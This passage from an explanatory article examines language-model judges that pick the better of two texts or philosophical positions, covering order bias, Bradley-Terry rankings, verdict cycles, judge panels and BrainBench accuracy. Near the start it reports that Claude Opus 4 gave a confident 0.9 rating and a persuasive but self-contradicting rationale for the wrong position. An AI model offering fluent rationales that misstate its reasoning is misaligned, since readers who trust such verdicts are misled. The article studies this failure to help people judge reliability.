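# Unexplained verdicts by language models on which of two positions is better

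## What it means for a model to prefer one position without explaining why

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Since 2023, researchers and companies have widely used such models as judges, giving a model two texts, mostly chatbot replies or summaries, asking which is better and recording the answer. A model asked to compare two philosophical positions will also return an answer, often with no proof or stated rule. It is hard to say when, if ever, such an answer deserves belief.

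Take a small case. Many philosophers hold that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a claim about what somebody ought to do. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, include a tongue-in-cheek counterexample. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows, and both premises look like plain descriptions. Here are two positions on where the trick lies:

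- Position A: the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought".
- Position B: the premise that everything she believes is true is itself, in part, a claim about what people ought to do.

Suppose somebody shows a judge both positions, asks for one letter, and gets "A".

"A" is a bad answer here. Three of the researchers rated both objections on a scale from 0 to 1. Position A got 0, 0 and 0.05, and position B got 0.95, 1 and 1. Someone can report that Aunt Dahlia has a moral belief without being committed to it, but anyone who calls all her beliefs true endorses every "ought" among them. Still, a fairly capable model might well answer "A". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to rate position A by itself, it gave 0.9 and wrote a confident argument that the premise "smuggles in normative content". In the same passage, it correctly wrote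 that the premise describes what someone believes, but then continued as if that made no difference.

### Verdict, rationale and theory

The letter "A" is a pairwise verdict, meaning a verdict on which of two items is better. It is a direct verdict if the judge gives it immediately and a reasoned verdict if the judge writes out reasoning first. The passage about smuggling is a rationale, the reasons a judge states for its verdict before or after giving it.

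A theory is a rule or set of principles that a person can state and apply to new cases without the model. For Aunt Dahlia, the theory might be that a premise reporting a moral claim does not assert it, but a premise calling the claim true does. Anyone can apply that rule to a hotel handbook. "The handbook says guests ought to tip" only reports a moral claim, while "Everything in the handbook is correct" also asserts that guests ought to tip, if the handbook says so.

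Many rationales, such as "Position A is clear and goes to the heart of the matter," contain no theory that would help decide the next case. A rationale may also have played no part in producing the verdict, since the model generates both and can justify a verdict it would have given anyway.

Models already give verdicts on many philosophical questions. David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave a variety of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire about major positions that a large group of philosophers had answered. Northeastern University reports that most models often agreed with one another even where the philosophers tended to disagree. The models probably learned from much the same text, so their agreement should not count as many independent judgments.

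A model that answers only "A" gives readers no steps to check, whereas a formal explanation would let them check the verdict themselves. The explanation could be a proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, or a procedure that anyone can run. In approval voting, for example, voters mark as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most marks wins, so anyone who doubts the result can recount. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude, nobody had to trust Claude, because other programs could check every step.

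That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists several independent checkers that accepted it. On paper, the proof would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still had to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a mismatch. A short piece of Lean code looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot that quickly. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of "position B is the better objection", or of answers to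 conceptual questions generally (roughly, questions with no accessible true answer and no agreed method, on which argument can still make progress), so verdicts on them need some other kind of support.

### Ways to get a verdict

"The model prefers A" is shorthand for a result under one particular procedure, and several are in use.

The bluntest way to get a preference from a model is forced choice. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), presents Option A and Option B, followed by the question of which the model would prefer and the instruction "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." This is easy to run and always yields an answer that can be counted, but a strong preference, a random pick and complete indifference all come out as one letter. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy,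 and also allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends." The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. So forced choice can produce many verdicts that a model would not have given if it could have answered neutrally.

Dropping the neutral answers made the remaining ones more informative. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the rank correlation between the values it endorsed in the abstract and the values its forced choices favoured in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained for ranking the values. There is also no settled correction for the effect of forcing a choice. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier studies that disagree about the direction of that effect.

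A model's answer probabilities measure its preference more finely than the single letter it outputs. Before producing that letter, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose it gives 0.60 to "A" and 0.20 to "B", with the rest spread over openings like "Both" or "The". Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to sum to one gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 for A. If the company behind the model does not reveal these probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measured choice probabilities for 28 models on 687 clear moral scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models expressed uncertainty but some had clear preferences, a difference that a single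 letter per scenario would have hidden. A probability of 0.75 still describes only the model's output. Verdicts at 0.75 are right three times in four only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

The judge can also score each position separately, as in the 0.9 for position A above, and the scores can then be compared. This scales well, since fifty positions need 50 scores but make 1,225 pairs. However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that separate scores may miss subtle differences between two particular items. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probability, can recover some of these differences. For example, two positions may both have 7 out of 9 as their most probable score but have averages of 7.2 and 6.6.

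Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on 2,985 pairs of chatbot replies with a known preferred reply. Going by the most probable score, GPT-4o declared a tie on 17% of the pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. On those ties, the average scores, weighted by probability, had an accuracy of 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the judges' probabilities contained a usable preference even when their most probable scores were tied.

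It is also possible to ask for no judgement at all, and to compare how probable the model makes each text. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, mention GPTScore as an early method of this type. Since the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, longer texts automatically come out less probable, and the usual remedy is to average the log-probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

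Perplexity is the exponential of minus this number, so low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well. One study that *GYROval* cites compared scoring methods on a survey of values across ten models and found perplexity the most robust. But it seems a risky measure for philosophical positions, because a familiar view in familiar words is easy to predict whether or not it is any good.

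Finally, the judge can write out reasoning and then give its letter. The corresponding prompt in *Incoherent Values?* tells the model to take its time and to finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Token probabilities are much less useful at that point, because the letter is nearly certain by the end of the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two replies, the standard deviation of its answer (on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. But the model could have written different reasoning and ended on the other letter, so to see the remaining uncertainty an experimenter has to sample the reasoning and answer together many times and count the letters.

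### Correcting for order

Any procedure that shows two items together has to put one of them first, and judges often favour an item because of its position, which is called order bias. In an invented example, a judge chooses item 1 with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. The average, (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675, estimates the judge's preference with the effect of order removed. The order bias is the gap of 0.25, so item 1's position moves its probability 0.125 above or below the average.

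Qian and colleagues write the same correction as

$$p'_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{ij} + (1 - p_{ji})\right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ when $i$ comes first. In the example $p_{12}$ = 0.80 and $p_{21}$ = 0.45. For a judge without order bias these two would sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.25, and the excess is again 0.25.

Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an item wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and anything else is a tie. Item 1 passes because 0.80 and 0.55 are both above one half. If the figures were 0.80 and 0.35, the judge would typically switch sides with the order, and the result would be a tie under the strict rule, while averaging would still give a slight preference of 0.575. The strict rule is probably safer for a single pair that matters, and averaging discards less information when there are many pairs to combine.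 Neither method removes a bias towards a feature of the text itself, such as greater length, because that bias affects the judge's choice in both orders.

### From many verdicts to one ranking

For more than two positions the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every position $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that

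$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Say a judge gives 30 verdicts on each pair among positions X, Y and Z, half of them in each order. X beats Y 20 times, Y beats Z 20 times, and X beats Z 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all of this: 4/(4+2) is two thirds, 2/(2+1) is two thirds, and 4/(4+1) is four fifths. Ninety verdicts have become one ranking, X over Y over Z, with distances. (Only the ratios count, so 8, 4 and 2 would do equally well.)

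The formula assumes that odds multiply. If X is 2 to 1 against Y, and Y is 2 to 1 against Z, then X has to be 4 to 1 against Z. Real verdicts won't obey this exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. It returns strengths even when there is no sensible ranking to find. If one count changes so that X beats Z only 12 times out of 30, then X mostly beats Y, Y mostly beats Z, and Z mostly beats X, which violates transitivity (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z). The best-fitting strengths are then about 1.09, 1 and 0.91. They still rank X above Z and give X a 54% chance of beating Z, when the actual figure is 40%, and the ranking alone doesn't show this mismatch.

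The model also accepts probabilities, such as the 0.675 above, in place of wins and losses. This uses more of the judge's output, but Qian and colleagues note that when the probabilities contradict one another badly, keeping only the direction of each verdict can give a better ranking. They also extend the model to several judges by fitting an extra number for each one. This number is larger for noisier judges, so their verdicts count for less.

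Strengths are not a theory in the sense above, because they don't explain why X is ahead and can't be used to place a fourth position without consulting the judge again.

### The 2023 result, and what trust consists of

Model judges became common after Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties and pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of votes, and two people agreed with each other on 81%. Including those cases as ties lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. This is strong support for using GPT-4 to judge chatbot replies, where the aim is to measure what people prefer. It is weaker support for using it to judge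 philosophical positions, because people can like a position that is wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cautions that such studies do not directly establish that smaller, locally run models judge as reliably.

Zheng and colleagues also presented the judge's explanations as a benefit. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have been willing because GPT-4 had noticed things they had missed, or simply because a fluent rationale is persuasive. Claude Opus 4's case for position A would probably have persuaded some people too.

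Whether to trust a verdict depends partly on whether the judge is consistent and accurate. A judge is consistent if it gives compatible verdicts when somebody repeats the comparison, reorders it or combines it with others. Consistency isn't enough, because a judge that always picks the longer text is also very consistent. A judge is accurate if its verdicts agree with the true answer, or with expert judgement where nobody knows the answer. Accuracy is much better evidence, but a judge could be accurate because it has absorbed what textbooks say, and then fail on a position that no textbook discusses.

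A verdict should also respond to good reasons, changing when something relevant changes and staying the same when something irrelevant does. Suppose a judge correctly prefers position B about Aunt Dahlia, and the premise that everything she believes is true is then replaced with the premise that everything she believes about racehorses is true. The new premise doesn't bring in an "ought" about marriage, so the point position B made no longer holds. A judge that chose B for the right reason should become much less sure of it, while one that chose B only for how it sounded will keep choosing it.

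## Whether the same question gets the same verdict

Suppose a judge prefers position B about Aunt Dahlia. The easiest ways to check that verdict, which don't require an expert or an answer key, are to repeat the question word for word, show the two positions in the other order, or add a third position and see whether the verdicts are consistent. A judge can pass the first test but fail the second, or pass the first two but fail the third. Most of the evidence comes from verdicts on chatbot answers and summaries, though a few studies use moral cases, which are closer to philosophical positions.

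### Repeating the question

A model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.8 will answer "B" one time in five, and at temperature 0 it should always answer "A".

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, with average scores from the judges of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 for the two sets of answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their question, but this varied widely. About three questions in ten got the same verdict every time, while another 28% got minority verdicts in more than a fifth of runs. With a 20% minority, two runs disagree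 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so these figures combine chance with order bias.

At temperature 0 the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 2.9% of one judge's verdicts flipped at temperature 0. Yagubyan's likely explanation for the remaining variation is that the provider's computers group requests differently each time, which slightly changes how they round numbers. Temperature 0 makes verdicts more repeatable partly by hiding doubt, since a judge at 0.51 for A and a judge at 0.99 for A will both answer "A" every time.

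The alternative is to keep the randomness and take a majority vote. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, but the less stable half of the questions needed 15 runs to reach even 90%. This is expected. If a judge picks A with probability 0.8, a majority of 11 runs goes to A about 99% of the time, but if the probability is 0.6, only about 75%. Voting identifies the answer the judge favours, so if that answer is wrong, more runs make a wrong verdict more likely.

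The verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### Swapping the order

Some judges repeat their verdicts almost perfectly because they keep choosing the answer in the same place. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. They used temperature 0 and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself on repeated questions, where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest order bias. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the first answer should have won half the time, but its share was 19 percentage points away from half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeat agreement,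 with a gap of 12.5 points. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports the same contrast for judges of edited images. The judge qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when asked again and 60.9% when the two images changed places.

Stronger models generally had less order bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, but not always. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, all from 2026, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, 0.2. The bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest gap of 4.1 points on MT-Bench, the chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues assembled in 2023. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on news summaries and found 908 comparisons on which its two verdicts conflicted. In 794 of them the model chose the second-shown summary both times, and in one it chose the first-shown summary both times.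 Low order bias on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of low bias on another, and anyone who wants verdicts on philosophical positions should test those positions in both orders.

An average gap can also understate how many verdicts depend on the order. If a judge favours the first slot on half of the close pairs and the second slot on the other half, its average order bias is zero, even though all those verdicts depend on the order. Counting the pairs whose verdict changes with the order is more informative.

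Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with a test suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so a full run takes 19,500 verdicts. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

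Write $y_{ij}$ for the verdict when answer $i$ comes first: 1 if the judge prefers $i$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. Swapping the order should only change the sign. SAGE's first measure, instability under swapping, is the share of pairs on which it does something else. For $n$ answers,

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\,\right]$$

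where the bold 1 counts 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A judge that always picks the first slot scores 1, and one that tosses a fair coin every time scores about 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of the thirteen models Feng and colleagues tested, scoring 0.072 on the easy version and 0.250 on the hard one. GPT-5-Chat scored 0.143 and 0.436. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.502 on the hard version, about as unstable as the coin. The models ran at their default temperatures, so the scores include some chance variation as well as order bias. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost no average order bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs.

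Harder questions don't always make a judge less stable. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult items on which one answer is objectively correct. The median share of verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell by about two fifths. A plausible reason is that a strong judge can find the decisive mistake in a JudgeBench answer, and then the order matters little. Two answers in SAGE's hard version may have no decisive difference. Rival philosophical positions may or may not have one, and the two about Aunt Dahlia do, though a judge has to notice it.

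Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to 50 of the questions, and got instability of 0.145 on the easy version and 0.332 on the hard one. They concluded that human judgement is an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could answer from memory. The figures therefore measure how often two people disagree, not whether one person would change their mind when the order is swapped. A comparable test of models would give each order to a different model. Yagubyan's two judges, from the same company, reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of 29 questions.

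### Looking for cycles

A judge can be stable on every pair and still contradict itself. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever item in each pair comes first. Its instability is 0, but no ranking of the three items fits all three verdicts.

SAGE's second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a valid ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\text{changes} = \min_{\text{rankings } O} \; \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}\,\right]$$

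where $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. The three items here give six verdicts, since each pair appears twice. Try the ranking A, B, C. It agrees with the verdicts on A against B and on B against C, and disagrees only about C against A. That pair appears in both orders, so two verdicts have to change. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also cost two changes each. The reverse ranking C, B, A costs four, and calling everything a tie costs six. No ranking costs zero, because of the cycle, and none costs one, because this judge gives matching verdicts in the two orders and so does any ranking. The answer is 2.

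A judge with a different fault might rank A and B above C in both orders but, between A and B, pick whichever comes first. One of the three pairs is unstable, so the judge's instability is 1/3. Changing either of the two verdicts on A and B would give a valid ranking, so the fewest changes needed is 1.

So every unstable pair forces at least one change, and the number of unstable pairs can be subtracted to see roughly how much of the inconsistency comes from real cycles. These are the results for SAGE's hard version, where each question has 15 pairs and 30 verdicts:

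| Judge | Unstable pairs per question | Fewest changes per question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.75 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.54 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.53 | 7.87 | 0.34 |
| Human annotators | 4.98 | 6.52 | 1.54 |

Nearly all of the models' inconsistency is in verdicts that change when the two positions are swapped. Reversing a stable pair takes two changes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's difference of 0.33 means reversing about one stable pair for every six questions. The human difference is much larger, probably because many people gave the verdicts on each question. When people have different but sensible rankings, their combined verdicts can easily form a cycle.

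Other studies count cycles directly. If a judge decided each of three comparisons by coin toss, 2 of the 8 possible outcomes would be cycles, so a rate near 25% suggests guessing. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaged over both answer orders and found cycles in 21% to 23% of cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo, close to the rate for guessing. For the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was 4% when the three chatbots being compared differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. Order bias explained many of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, but some remained even where swapping the answers changed none of the three verdicts. Newer judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions.

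Even a low rate of cyclic triples can leave many rankings with a cycle, because just eight items make 56 triples. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges each compared eight summaries of every document, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Cycles also make a ranking depend on how it is built. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by how often each one beat a fixed opponent, and repeated this with each of the 20 as the opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same rank in all the lists. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths avoids the choice of opponent, and it raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

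Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to conceptual questions, *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of short situations and asked which was morally worse. Each situation broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The models gave direct verdicts, and the researchers read off the token probabilities. The seven principles make 21 pairs. Each model judged them at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of verdicts per model and 60 in all.

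In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable verdicts all fitted a single ranking of the principles. If the 21 verdicts in a set were decided by coin toss, they would fit some ranking only about once in 416 tries. But the preferences were mostly weak. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking with every verdict at a probability of 0.9 or more, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Showing the same situations in the other order changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked breaches of physical care first among wrongs under one order and second from the bottom under the other.

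Averaging removed most of this variation. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over severities and orders, four of the five models had a clean ranking, with breaches of physical care always worst and disloyalty always least bad. They call this an artefact because the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. That seems a little too harsh, since the average of several noisy measurements often equals none of them and can still be the best estimate. But a person who asks the model one moral question gets a single verdict, and the average is little help in judging how far to trust it.

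### Shifting criteria

Feng and colleagues suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from "situational preference", meaning that the judge's criteria shift from one pair of answers to the next. For example, among three objections to an argument, A might be clearer than B, B deeper than C, and C more original than A. A judge that goes by whichever quality differs most within a pair could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, with a good reason each time.

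To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question, a list of criteria for a good answer, and apply it to every pair. Instability fell by 16.1% and the fewest changes by 11.0%. So shifting criteria probably play a part, but about five sixths of the instability remained. The rubric might also have helped by making the judge more careful. A comparison with a fresh rubric for every pair would help to separate these explanations, because it would encourage the same care without fixing the criteria. A fixed rubric can also be a bad one. A judge that consistently rewards originality in objections will be more stable but no better at finding the flaw in Aunt Dahlia's argument.

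Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one from run to run. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and varied the order, wording and labels. They used a stricter test than looking for cycles. If a judge has a single ranking with independent random noise, and picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All the models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even with wording and order fixed.

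A judge that switches between several rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. On many of the tasks, a mixture of rankings predicted the models' choices better than one noisy ranking. But in 8 of 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used only one ranking, so switching between rankings can't be the whole explanation.

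No single ranking can put A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can satisfy at most two of the three, so for any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If a judge makes each of these choices with a probability of 0.9, the total is 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce but criteria that depend on the pair can. Wasson and colleagues checked whether their models' moral verdicts fitted any mixture of rankings, and only 13 of the 60 sets did. The check is strict, since a set can fail because a few verdicts are slightly out of line, but the result suggests that a mixture usually does not fully explain direct verdicts on moral cases.

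### Panels of judges

One remedy for an inconsistent judge is to ask several. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, their majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Real panels are much closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, so their unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Feng and colleagues also found only small gains in consistency. On SAGE's hard version, a panel of three strong models had an instability of 0.245, compared with 0.250 for its best member. Having several copies of one model debate the answers usually increased instability, from 0.129 to 0.334 for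 a small Qwen model on the easy version.

A panel may do better if it gives less weight to bad judges. Qian and colleagues' weighted version of the Bradley-Terry model estimates each judge's noisiness from the verdicts alone. They tested it on eight small models that compared news summaries. The weights had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely each judge produced cycles and 0.72 with its agreement with human scores. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave a rank correlation with human scores of about 45%. Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking raised it to 49.4%, and adding the weights raised it to 50.5%. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4% with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The weighted panel was therefore about as good as its best member, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which member is best. As Qian and colleagues point out, better agreement does not mean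 that biases common to all the judges have gone. For example, if every judge is biased toward objections that sound sophisticated, the panel will be too.

### A floor on the error rate

When a judge's verdicts are inconsistent, some must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If the judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken. More generally, suppose there is a true ranking of the six answers to a SAGE question, perhaps with ties. The judge has then made at least as many errors as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to match a valid ranking, because the true ranking is one of the valid ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this means at least 4.08 errors in 30 verdicts (13.6%) on the hard version and at least 1.09 in 30 (3.6%) on the easy version.

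The argument works only if a true ranking exists. Two philosophical positions might be incomparable, meaning that each is better in some respects and there is no fact about which is better overall. In that case, the verdicts in a cycle need not be wrong about any particular respect. A verdict that changes with the order in which the positions are presented is still a bad sign, because that order has nothing to do with the merits of either position.

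Consistency does not show that a judge's verdicts are correct. A judge that ranks answers in exactly the reverse of the true order scores 0 on both of SAGE's measures and gets every verdict wrong. Wasson and colleagues make the same point about moral competence. They argue that a model's choices must be transitive for it to count as weighing values, but that transitive choices don't prove it is doing so.

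Consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across Feng and colleagues' thirteen models, the rank correlation between how much a model's verdicts changed and its error rate on 599 questions with known answers was 0.88. That helps in choosing a judge, but not in deciding how far to trust a particular verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) split four judges' verdicts on JudgeBench by whether they stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. Verdicts that changed were correct 47% to 51% of the time, about what one would expect, since exactly one of the two verdicts is right when a judge picks a different answer in each order. Verdicts that stayed the same were correct only 60% to 69% of the time.

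## How often the verdict is right when the answer later becomes known

The cleanest way to measure a judge's accuracy is to collect its verdicts on questions that an experiment settles and count how many were right. Researchers have done this for neuroscience results, ideas in AI research and the training of AI models. In each case the judge picked one of two candidates, and researchers could score its answer without an explanation.

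### Spotting the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The test pairs each abstract with a copy that keeps the background and methods but changes the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The copy has to make sense, so any later mention of "this decrease" has to change too. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the copies and GPT-4 wrote another 100. The task is to tell which version is the original.

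Luo and colleagues inferred each model's verdict from perplexity rather than asking for it in words. They fed the model the two versions separately and calculated the perplexity of each, which is one divided by the (geometric) average probability the model gave each token. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's verdict. In their illustration, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered copy 2.173, which correspond to average probabilities of 0.69 and 0.46, so the model picks the original. Real gaps are probably much smaller, since the two versions share most of their words.

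This kind of verdict can't have order bias, because the model scores each text separately. It can't produce cycles either, because each text gets a single number, and numbers can always be ranked. Perplexity seemed a risky measure for philosophical positions because it favors familiar wording. That is less of a problem in BrainBench, where the two texts have nearly the same wording and differ mainly in the result.

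Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy on the 200 human-written cases, where guessing gives 50%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. They were mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, with about ten years in neuroscience on average. Answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the case were right 66.2% of the time.

The models, now outdated, came from the Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families of 2022 and 2023. Those with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) did about as well as much larger ones, and versions tuned for conversation did 2 to 4 percentage points worse than the plain versions. So the result did not depend on a model being especially capable or good at producing explanations.

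If the editing made an altered sentence read slightly oddly, a model could pick the original without knowing any neuroscience. To check for this, Luo and colleagues tested the models on the altered sentences alone, without the background and methods, and accuracy fell sharply. An odd phrase would still be odd on its own, so the models must have relied heavily on the rest of the abstract. Replacing the surrounding material with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models used details of the particular study and not just its general topic.

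The models and the experts had difficulty with different cases. The rank correlation of case difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, but averaged 0.75 between two models. A panel of these models would therefore have repeated many of the same mistakes, and pairing a model with a neuroscientist had more potential to improve accuracy.

### Confidence

Luo and colleagues tested whether more confident verdicts were more often right. They used the size of the perplexity gap as a measure of confidence, sorted the cases by it, divided them into 20 equal groups and calculated the accuracy within each group. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, and also for the human experts, who had rated their confidence on a slider.

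Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it is weaker than a match between stated confidence and accuracy. Converting a perplexity gap of, say, 0.7 into a probability requires cases with known answers. If nine in ten verdicts with gaps of about that size were right, then 0.9 is a reasonable confidence for the next one. Without such cases, a reader can use the gap only to judge which verdicts to trust more than others.

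On some questions, a model's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experiments across the natural sciences, where the chance of guessing correctly is much lower than in a choice between two texts. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however confident they were, and whether or not they judged the outcome to be predictable without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable.

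The results may differ from BrainBench's partly because Luo and colleagues computed confidence from the models' probabilities instead of using the models' assessments of their own predictions. The questions were also very different. Either way, good calibration on neuroscience abstracts is little reason to expect good calibration on another kind of question.

### Had the models read the answers?

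BrainBench would be worthless if the models had memorised the original abstracts, since a memorised text has a low perplexity. Luo and colleagues checked this with an ordinary compression program called zlib, which shrinks a text by exploiting repetition and knows nothing about neuroscience. For each text $X$ with perplexity $\text{PPL}(X)$, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{ZLIB}(X)}{\text{PPL}(X)}$$

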